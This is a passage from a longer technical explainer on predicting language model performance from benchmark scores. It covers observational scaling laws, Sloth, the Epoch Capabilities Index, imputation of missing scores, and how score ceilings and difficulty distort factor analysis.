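Analysts may disagree about how many factors a score matrix contains, but they can test whether a few factors are enough to predict scores outside it. An observational scaling law condenses a model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a few numbers to predict its result on a different task. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method.

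A standard scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. To fit one, a laboratory trains the same design at several sizes and draws a line through the results. Few researchers can afford this, and a public family such as Llama 2 (with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) usually has only three to five models. Combining models from different families doesn't help, because some developers get much better performance than others from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with capability, as measured by benchmarks on which most public models have already been tested.

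### From benchmark scores to a prediction

They collected the scores of 77 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no instruction training, from 21 families. Five of the eight benchmarks have come up already: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA. The others were ARC-Challenge (school science), HumanEval (short programming problems) and XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to, in several languages). Principal component analysis then reduces each model's eight scores to three:

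S = ΓB

B lists the model's scores, each minus the average score on that benchmark. Γ (capital gamma) is the table of component weights, with three rows and eight columns, and S lists the model's three component scores.

The first component is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variance. The second, which Ruan and colleagues call reasoning, emphasises mathematics and coding. The third mostly reflects programming. Together, the three account for about 97% of the variance.

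The 97% is less impressive than it sounds because the scores were not standardised, which gives benchmarks with a wider spread more weight. HellaSwag scores in the paper's data run from 27% to 89%, but TruthfulQA scores only from about 32% to 60%. Three components could therefore miss much of the variation in TruthfulQA and still capture nearly all of the total.

The next step relates the components to compute within each family:

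S ≈ a + b log C

C is training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments in the training text). The intercepts a and slopes b each contain one number per component, and every family has its own. For the first component, the line explains more than 90% of the variance within families whose models share a training recipe. The fit is looser for the other two. Families thus differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but within a family each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. (The components partly track model size, then, and Kearns compares the method with an alternative that is easier to discuss along with the effects of size.)

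Finally, an S-shaped curve maps the components to the new task:

Y ≈ (1 − h) + h × σ(β·S + α)

Y is the score on the new task, from 0 to 1, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. β holds one weight per component, and β·S is the weighted sum of the component scores. α shifts the curve left or right. h lies between 0.8 and 1 and sets the minimum score at 1 − h. The analyst estimates β, α and h from models that have already taken the new task, then uses them to predict another model's score from its component scores.

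This last equation does not include compute, so the method works for GPT-4 and other models whose developers keep their training compute secret. Ruan and colleagues use the compute equation mainly to make results easier to read, by converting β·S + α into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to perform equally well.

On that scale, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 7 for unscrambling words and by about 245 for subtracting three-digit numbers. A model that scored 2% on both would rise to 13% on the first and 83% on the second. Researchers had described such abilities as "emergent", meaning they seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. With only five models spread over a wide range of compute, a steep but smooth curve is easy to mistake for a sudden jump.

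### Tests on harder tasks and on agents

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, and tested them on the 30 larger ones. They tried four supposedly emergent tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by lowering the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and leaving GSM8K out of the predictors. The components predicted the larger models' scores much better than compute did. Their predictions were less accurate for transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks covers anything similar.

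They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This is better evidence than an ordinary held-out test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist. The predictions matched the results well on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off on GSM8K without step-by-step prompting, though still better than predictions based on compute.

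Ruan and colleagues also tested whether scores on seven ordinary, non-agentic benchmarks could predict how well models perform as agents, which carry out a task by taking a series of actions. They measured agent performance with AgentBench and AgentBoard, which each combine a variety of such tasks, and used instruction-trained models such as Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They held out the top 10% of models on each agent benchmark (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The predictions came close to the held-out models' actual scores, even though these were well above the scores of every model used for fitting.

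That result rests on very few models. Holding out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead produced predictions that were too low but still followed the right trend. Predictions on the agent tasks were best with two or three components, rather than the general component alone.

### Prediction without a shared ability

The component weights can be converted back into weights on the original benchmarks. This shows which scores the predictions depend on.

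| Benchmark | AgentBench | AgentBoard | Three-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.63 | 3.36 | 20.39 |
| MMLU | 2.34 | −0.10 | 2.17 |
| GSM8K | −0.42 | 2.28 | not used |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.82 | −0.31 | 2.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| WinoGrande | 0.54 | 0.14 | −7.96 |
| HellaSwag | 0.32 | −0.55 | −3.44 |
| XWinograd | not used | not used | 34.27 |

In the AgentBench formula, a 10-point gain on HumanEval multiplies the odds of success by 1.3, so a predicted score of 30% becomes about 36%. HumanEval has the largest weight in the formulas for both agent benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability drives agentic performance.

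The rest of the table is a reason to interpret the weights cautiously. General knowledge (MMLU) matters a great deal for AgentBench but not for AgentBoard, while school mathematics (GSM8K) matters a great deal for AgentBoard and has a negative weight for AgentBench. The multilingual pronoun test has the largest weight for subtraction, although subtracting presumably doesn't involve resolving pronouns. When benchmarks correlate this strongly, weight can shift between them with little effect on the predictions, so accurate predictions do not make the weights meaningful.

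A successful prediction shows that the ordinary benchmarks contain information about the new task, for models like those in the sample, but not that the benchmarks and the task measure the same ability. In the earlier example of two coding and two knowledge benchmarks, the best prediction of Knowledge A from the coding scores gives each score a weight of one third. This prediction accounts for 40% of the variance in Knowledge A, even though the knowledge benchmarks share a skill that the coding benchmarks do not measure.

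Successful predictions also don't show that the relation will hold if training changes. Suppose a developer finds a way to raise both coding scores by one standard deviation without affecting knowledge. The formula would predict a rise of two thirds of a standard deviation on Knowledge A, but the actual score would not change. Leaked test questions would cause a similar error, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for them. If HumanEval problems got into a model's training text, its predicted agent score would rise along with its HumanEval score. The same caution applies to later tests that predict each 2026 benchmark from the others.

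### Predicting a model before anyone trains it

Ruan's agent formula needs a model that already exists and has taken the ordinary benchmarks. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large model would rather have the forecast first. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, addressed this by predicting a large model's scores from a smaller member of its family. They assume that each skill θ depends on the number of parameters s and training tokens t:

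θ = a + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s)(log t)

Each family has its own intercept a for each skill, but all families share the slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃. One small model is then enough to estimate a family's intercepts, and the shared slopes do the rest. A second equation converts skills into a benchmark score:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(λ·θ + d)

This is a factor model inside the curve used in item response theory. Here c is again the score expected from guessing, λ (lambda) is the list of the benchmark's loadings on the skills, and d reflects how easy the benchmark is.

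Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on the 12 benchmarks of the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each test family, they kept only the smallest model in the training data and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that modelled every benchmark separately, so using shared skills simplified the model without making it less accurate. Sloth also often beat formulas based on total compute, including one that predicted principal components as an intermediate step. For AgentBench, however, they had to drop the family intercepts to avoid overfitting, so the forecasts did not account for differences between families.

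With three skills, the loadings could be interpreted as reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. With two, instruction following merged with the other skills, and with four, that interpretation no longer held. Like the retention rules, good predictions do not establish how many skills there are or what they are.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the same idea a more rigorous statistical basis. The framework treats each family's intercepts as random draws from a common distribution, which makes it possible to estimate how the family skills correlate and how uncertain the slopes are. The data cover 285 models from 170 families, counting a base model and its instruction-trained version as separate families. Only 98 of the models appear on both versions of the leaderboard, so the link between the older and newer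 benchmarks depends on about a third of the sample.

They used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, to settle on four skills. To fix the axes, they picked four benchmarks and allowed each to load on only one skill. MATH defines mathematics, IFEval (following precise instructions) defines instruction following, HellaSwag defines common sense, and BBH defines logical and linguistic reasoning. The analyst therefore decides in advance what each factor should represent, unlike in an oblique rotation. The family intercepts for the BBH skill correlated at more than 0.5 with those for mathematics and for common sense, which Ruan's uncorrelated components could not have shown.

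The slopes differ between skills, and the standard errors show which differences to believe:

| Skill | Slope for model size (standard error) | Slope for training data (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) |
| Common sense | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) |
| Instruction following | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) |

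Mathematics seems to benefit more from additional data, and common sense from a larger model. For logical and linguistic reasoning, the estimated effects of data and model size are too uncertain to say which matters more. Instruction following depends only weakly on either, which Cai and colleagues attribute to training done after the base model is finished.

The framework also gives a 95% interval for each prediction, and nearly all the observed scores of the withheld models fell inside these intervals. The intervals were wide for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR, whose scores do not rise steadily with model size. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores themselves, which a larger sample would not remove.

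The skills depend partly on the statistical model used to define them. Polo and colleagues found that instruction training slightly weakened reasoning, whereas Cai and colleagues found that it might slightly help mathematics. The two groups share several members and much of their data, so their definitions of the skills are a likely cause of the difference.

Sloth and the later framework also assume that every family gains equally from more parameters and data. A new training method could easily violate this assumption, and Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work. The S-shaped curve is also an approximation. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that some tasks level off or get worse as models grow. On 66 tasks, they reduced the average error from 3.56 to 1.99 percentage points by replacing the logistic curve with a neural network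 that assumes no particular shape.

### Do the predictions hold for reasoning models and newer agents?

The models used to fit the original formulas improved mainly through more or better pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues warned that this change could invalidate forecasts fitted to earlier models.

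Their own tests mostly concern the earlier period. They took 38 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard and predicted each benchmark from the first principal component of the other five, always fitting to older models and testing on newer ones. The typical error (root mean square) was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 using Elo ratings, 10.2 using training compute and 14.6 using release date. The Elo ratings come from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. So a general component predicts benchmark scores better than release date alone, at least over these test periods, some of which were as short as two months.

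Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings for their agent forecasts because many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores needed to compute the component, so these forecasts don't test the component. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. This complicates any prediction from ordinary benchmark scores, which contain no information about which scaffold someone will use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the study's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

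*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports a broader test on newer models. Its score matrix covers 84 models, including 51 reasoning models, and 133 benchmarks, many of them agentic, with scores in 23% of the cells. The method predicts each score from the model's average and the benchmark's average, plus a correction built from two factors. Adding more factors made predictions of hidden scores worse.

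When half of a model's known scores were hidden, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. This is close to the noise in the data, since repeating a run can change a score by 1 to 3 points and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. But the errors have a long tail, so some are much larger than the median. Predicting from two factors also leaves some information unused. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) reports reducing the error by up to 28% by combining this kind of prediction with data on the models' answers.

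Zeng and Papailiopoulos then predicted the scores of 27 models from the reasoning era, up to GPT-5.1, using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when one of the new model's scores was known, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The error falls partly because they count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. This affects the 9.2 figure least, since only one score was known.

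Even so, the relations between benchmarks did not collapse when reasoning models arrived. But this test is easier than predicting across a change in training method, because predictions for later models could use data from earlier reasoning models. A stricter test would fit the formula only to models without reasoning training.

The evidence on agents is less direct. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict all the other scores and found GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, none of which is agentic. Predicting from these five gave a median error of 3.9 points. That figure pools all kinds of benchmarks and again counts the known scores as perfect predictions, so agentic scores could be much harder to predict than the average. The sixth benchmark chosen was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line.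 It may well contain information that the first five lack, though the search also favours benchmarks with many reported scores.

The meaning of the second dimension also seems to have changed. In Ruan's base models, mathematics and coding both loaded heavily on the second component. In the 2026 matrix, coding and long-document tasks are at one end of the second factor, and competition mathematics and agentic web search are at the other. Some of the difference must come from the choice of benchmarks. Still, a formula that used the 2024 component to predict a 2026 agent's performance would treat mathematical and coding ability as nearly the same, even though the newer scores separate them.

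## How does one capability index join benchmarks that few models share?

Score matrices that cover several years have many gaps, as Krakauer's did, and a model from early 2023 may share no benchmark with one from late 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill only 19% of the matrix.

Ordinary factor analysis starts from a full table of correlations, which is hard to get with gaps like these. One option is to drop models and benchmarks until no gaps remain. Krakauer did this, going from 39 models and 14 benchmarks to 19 models and five benchmarks, which discarded much of the data. Another is to compute each correlation from whichever models have both scores. But each correlation then describes a different group of models, and the results can contradict one another. If benchmarks A and B both correlate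 at 0.9 with benchmark C, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more within any one group of models, yet a different group could easily give 0.2. And if no model has scores on both A and B, their correlation can't be computed at all.

Ho and colleagues use the S-shaped curve of item response theory, rather than the correlation table, to place every model and every benchmark on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes and updates the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

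### One scale for models and benchmarks

The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is again the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope (the discrimination in the earlier formula). Unlike that formula, this one has no term for guessing, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

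The published index first corrects scores for guessing. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a score at chance level becomes 0, so 70% on a four-option test becomes 60%.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The sum includes only pairs of models and benchmarks that have a score, so missing scores don't have to be filled in. The fit produces 253 numbers from the 1,324 scores, or about one for every five scores.

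The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between the two matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and found that other anchors made little difference. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

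### Two models linked by a third

Suppose an old model has a score only on an easy benchmark and a new model has a score only on a hard one. A third model, Bridge, has scores on both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | no score |
| Bridge | 88% | 12% |
| New | no score | 73% |

Give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and both benchmarks a slope of 1. Turning the curve around gives C − D = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. The calculation then goes from one model to the next:

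1. Old scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
2. Bridge scores 88% there, and log(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, so its capability is 2.
3. Bridge scores 12% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty. The difficulty is therefore 4.
4. New scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above the difficulty, at 5.

So New is 5 units ahead of Old, although the two models share no benchmark. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, about 2% for Old on the hard benchmark and 99% for New on the easy one.

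The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would give it a difficulty of 3 and New a capability of 3.5. It takes a second bridging model to tell which slope is right. A model that scores 95% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 3, so it should score 27% on the hard benchmark if the slope is 1 and 50% if the slope is 2.

It also depends on Bridge being equally good at both kinds of task. Suppose the easy benchmark tests knowledge, the hard one tests coding, and Bridge's developer trained it so heavily on code that it codes like a typical model one unit stronger. Its 12% then makes the hard benchmark look one unit easier than it is for typical models. The true difficulty is 5 and New should be at 6, so Bridge's specialism has lowered the estimate for New. With many bridging models, such errors should partly cancel, unless the models share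 a specialism.

Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. With a looser rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low estimated capabilities. The current rule for the ECI is stricter and requires four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's capability. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks yet, so most scores on those benchmarks are on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit somewhat overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty.

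### What one point means

One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. A point doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in test scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Moving from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

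Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends as much on the assumed curve as on the data. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve. Going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 55% under the straight line, but nearly four times as much under the S-shaped curve. The fits give little reason to prefer either curve, so comparisons of gains at distant parts of the scale are less reliable than the ranking of models.

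A model's score on the index is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The index has no maximum and no natural zero, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as a model at 80. A specialised model can also score low despite being very good in its own field.

A one-point lead on the index is usually too small to trust. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. The intervals are narrowest near GPT-5 because it is one of the two anchor models, whose scores have no uncertainty by definition. The interval for GPT-5.1 is about two points wide, while the interval for LLaMA-7B, from early 2023, is about 18.

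### The latest scores

Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the index and reports scores for 264 models. One of the 59 is METR's time horizon, so any agreement between the time horizon and the current index is partly due to this overlap.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the capability index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. By then GPT-6 Astra's score had risen to 169. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, and on 4 November it also published a report on moving the index from least squares to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability. Either could explain GPT-6 Astra's three-point rise, which equals about eleven weeks of progress at the recent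 rate.

That rate is 14 points a year. Epoch AI obtained it by fitting a line to the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and June 2026. The same method gives 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Extended to early November 2026, the line reaches about 168, so Claude Fable 5.2 is about six points above it, though the change of method makes the comparison inexact.

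### One dimension by assumption

A steadily rising index may look like evidence that AI capability is a single quantity. But the formula gives each model only one capability, so the fit would return a single scale however many separate skills the models had. Ho and colleagues write that one number "of course" cannot capture everything a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. (A later extension of the index uses four axes.)

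The fit between predictions and scores is therefore more informative than the index itself. On average, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. In a cross-validation comparison, where the analyst fits to most of the scores and predicts the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

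The fit is good for such a simple formula, but two distinct skills could also produce it, as in the earlier example with two coding and two knowledge benchmarks.

Some of the residuals line up with the developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. One would not expect random errors to show this pattern, and a principal component analysis of nearly the same data found a second component with a similar contrast.

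Epoch AI now measures some of these differences with separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index and scored 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

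Residuals can't reveal a skill that grows faster than the rest in every model, however. Suppose that each model's mathematical ability is exactly twice its general capability. On a mathematics benchmark with slope α and difficulty D, the formula becomes

α × (2C − D) = 2α × (C − D/2)

The right-hand side has the usual form, with a slope of 2α and a difficulty of D/2. The fit would give the benchmark a steep slope and leave no residual. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* accordingly warns that the separate indexes cannot be used to compare long-term progress between fields, because the method scales them all to rise at the general pace.

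The Bayesian version also estimates a noise level for each benchmark. A benchmark whose scores scatter widely around the curve has less influence on the models' estimated capabilities, which is sensible if the scatter is noise. But scores will also scatter widely if a benchmark mostly tests a skill that the others don't, and a formula with one dimension can't distinguish this from noise. In that case, the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that already agree with one another, and the common dimension looks stronger than it is.

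The choice of benchmarks matters in a similar way. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their set leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Their estimate of progress, 0.55 units a year on the original scale, was fairly stable when they dropped random benchmarks, with 95% of the estimates from 100 such selections between 0.43 and 0.64. But most random selections from a set that leans toward mathematics will lean the same way, so this test provides little evidence about the estimate a different set would give.

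### Filling in the gaps instead

An analyst can count the dimensions, instead of assuming there is only one, by estimating the missing scores (imputation) and then running a principal component analysis on the completed matrix. The imputation method can greatly change the number of dimensions found.

The crudest method replaces each missing score with the benchmark's average, which weakens correlations. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.6 and each lacks a random half of its scores, filling the gaps this way lowers the correlation to about 0.3. In practice the gaps are not random, because the models with no score on a hard new benchmark are mostly old and weak. The average of the strong models tested on it would be far too high for them.

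Predicting each missing score from the scores that a model does have is more realistic, but it has the opposite fault. Suppose again that two benchmarks correlate at 0.6. Every model has a score on the first, but only a random 20% have one on the second, and the analyst fills in the rest with a straight-line prediction. The filled-in scores lie exactly on the line, with none of the scatter of real ones, and the correlation in the completed matrix becomes

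0.6 / √(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6²) = 0.86

The first component's share of the variance rises from 80% to 93%, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the models. A more elaborate prediction, such as the two-factor method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, would have the same effect. That method suits their purpose of predicting scores. But if someone used it to fill in their mostly empty matrix and then counted the components, the count would largely reflect the two factors built into the method.

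Multiple imputation reduces the problem. The analyst completes the matrix many times, each time adding random scatter of a realistic size to every prediction, and compares the results. In the example, this brings the correlation back to about 0.6. The spread of the results shows how much the missing scores affect the estimate.

No method can measure the correlation between two benchmarks that have no models in common. If benchmarks A and B share no models but each correlates at 0.8 with benchmark C, the correlation between A and B could be anything from 0.28 to 1. Predicting both from C alone assumes that they share nothing else, which implies a correlation of 0.64. If A and B were both coding tests and C a knowledge test, the true correlation would probably be higher.

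The ECI avoids one of these faults because its fit uses no imputed scores. But it relates A to B through a single capability, which is as much an assumption as any imputation rule. A compromise is to fit several dimensions to the observed scores only, and Cai and colleagues did something close to this with their four skills. To check whether an extra dimension is real, the analyst can hide some known scores and see whether adding the dimension improves predictions of them. That check works only for the kinds of model-benchmark pairs that people have tested, and they have almost never run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark.

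## What do score ceilings and floors do to the factors?

A 2023 model would score close to zero on many benchmarks written in 2026, and a 2026 model would score close to 100% on many benchmarks from 2023, so few people run either test. When a score matrix does include such scores, they distort the factors in two ways. Near a ceiling or floor, models' scores differ so little that random error hides the differences, which lowers correlations. The curve relating score to ability also flattens near these limits, so an easy and a hard benchmark can appear to test different skills when both measure the same ability.

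### Less variation, lower correlations

Armies often select recruits with an aptitude test. Among the recruits, the test predicts job performance less well than it would among all applicants, because the low scorers are missing. Psychologists call this range restriction. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates it with 5,000 people for whom two measures correlate at 0.60. Selecting people on the first measure leaves the line that predicts the second from the first unchanged, but it lowers the correlation because the same scatter now surrounds a shorter stretch of that line.

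Let R be the correlation in the full group, and let k be the standard deviation in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the full group. The selected group's correlation is then

r = Rk / √(1 − R² + R²k²)

which is the correction formula in RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* solved for r. Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.60 to 0.35. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 across all models, and an analyst keeps only recent models with a quarter of the original spread, the correlation falls to 0.46.

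A ceiling has a similar effect even when no models are removed. Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability with 200 questions each, and the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logistic scale. The only noise is chance in which questions a model gets right.

| Type of benchmark | Average score | Spread due to ability | Random error | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
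| Open answers | 50% | 12 points | 3.5 points | 0.92 |
| Open answers | 98% | 1 point | 1 point | 0.5 |
| Four options | 26.5% | 0.8 points | 3.1 points | 0.06 |

Random error also shrinks near 100%, but more slowly than the real differences between models. Guessing makes a floor worse than a ceiling, because models that guess most of their answers still differ by luck. Longer tests help. With 2,000 questions, the correlation at 98% would be about 0.9.

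A saturated benchmark of this kind gets a low loading and a large unique variance, as if it measured a separate skill. If several benchmarks saturate together, the general factor's share of the variance falls even though the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

### One ability that looks like two

The second distortion can occur even without noise. For example, five models might have abilities from −2 to 2, with an easy benchmark at a difficulty of −2 and a hard one at +2. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and no guessing.

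| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 2% |
| −1 | 73% | 5% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |

Both benchmarks rank the models identically, and a single ability determines every score. Yet the Pearson correlation, the measure used so far, is only 0.79. The two weakest models are 23 points apart on the easy benchmark and 3 points apart on the hard one, and the reverse is true for the two strongest.

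A short calculation shows where the missing correlation goes. With ability written as θ, the percentages closely follow two curves:

easy ≈ 81 + 11.9θ − 3.4(θ² − 2)

hard ≈ 19 + 11.9θ + 3.4(θ² − 2)

Both benchmarks have the same straight part, 11.9θ, but the bend, θ² − 2, has opposite signs because the easy benchmark flattens out among strong models and the hard one among weak models. Over these five models, θ² − 2 is uncorrelated with θ, so a linear factor analysis treats it as a second factor. The straight part accounts for 89.4% of each benchmark's variance and the bend for 10.5%. Because the bends have opposite signs, their share is subtracted, and the correlation is 0.894 − 0.105, or 0.79.

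Suppose there are two easy and two hard benchmarks, and 20% of each one's variance is noise. The correlations would be 0.8 within each pair and 0.63 between pairs, almost the same as the 0.8 and 0.6 in the earlier example with two coding and two knowledge benchmarks. The correlations alone are not enough to tell whether the models have two skills or one skill tested at two levels of difficulty.

### Difficulty factors in psychology

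Psychologists were discussing this problem in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1941, J. P. Guilford factored a test of pitch discrimination and found a factor that followed the difficulty of the items. One possible explanation was that people use different abilities to hear large and small differences in pitch. Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, offered a statistical explanation. The more two items or tests differ in difficulty, the lower their maximum correlation, so a set with many levels of difficulty will produce additional factors. Ferguson suggested using tests of roughly equal difficulty.

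Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, called it a dilemma for factor analysts that even homogeneous material would yield more than one factor. They blamed the correlation coefficient and recommended tetrachoric correlations. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* (1944) showed that factoring whole tests of unequal difficulty also tends to introduce a spurious factor. That case is closer to AI benchmarks, since analysts usually factor each benchmark's overall percentage score.

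McDonald's *Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (1967) traced the extra factor to the bend in the curve relating ability to score. In data from Raven's matrices, the subtests' loadings on a second factor rose linearly with their average scores, and that factor matched the squared term of a single ability, as in the five-model example.

According to Hattie's *Methodology Review*, McDonald and Ahlawat settled much of the question in 1974 with simulated data. When scores rose in a straight line with ability, no spurious factors appeared, however much the items differed in difficulty. Spurious factors could appear when the relation between scores and ability was curved, and S-shaped curves in principle produced a whole series of them. McDonald and Ahlawat therefore proposed replacing "factors due to difficulty" with "factors due to nonlinearity".

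They also found that a factor whose loadings follow difficulty need not be spurious. McDonald likewise allows that easy and hard tasks may differ in kind, and gives Guilford's pitch test as a possible case. But Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, finds Ferguson's statistical explanation of the same data more convincing. The question is harder to settle for AI benchmarks, because developers often make a new benchmark harder by changing the kind of task, for example from answering a question to repairing a program. A factor shared by older benchmarks, such as the "Legacy QA" axis discussed later, could reflect an older kind of task, scores leveling off near the ceiling, or both.

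Krakauer's second component may be a difficulty factor. It accounts for 7% of the variance in the five-benchmark analysis, with weights of +0.62 for GSM8K, +0.34 for HumanEval, +0.04 for MMLU, −0.43 for MATH and −0.56 for GPQA Diamond. Krakauer interprets it as a contrast between execution and reasoning. But GSM8K and MATH have opposite signs even though both test mathematics, at school and competition level respectively, and the weights roughly follow the order in which models mastered the benchmarks. A single ability would produce the same pattern if scores flatten near their floors and ceilings. Five benchmarks are too few to decide between the two interpretations.

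### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level that seems attainable. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with its standard error:

S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

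The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. It was 0.7 or higher, which counts as high or very high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and 0.9 or higher for 14. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

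The count of 29 is less reliable than the order of the benchmarks, because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a 1,000-question benchmark with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 92%, this gives an index of 0.79, which is high. Using all 1,000 questions would give less than 0.001, in the lowest of their five categories. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks remained in the same category.

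A high index doesn't always mean scores are near 100% either. If the best model on the same test scored 20% and the fifth-best 18%, the index would be 0.96. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

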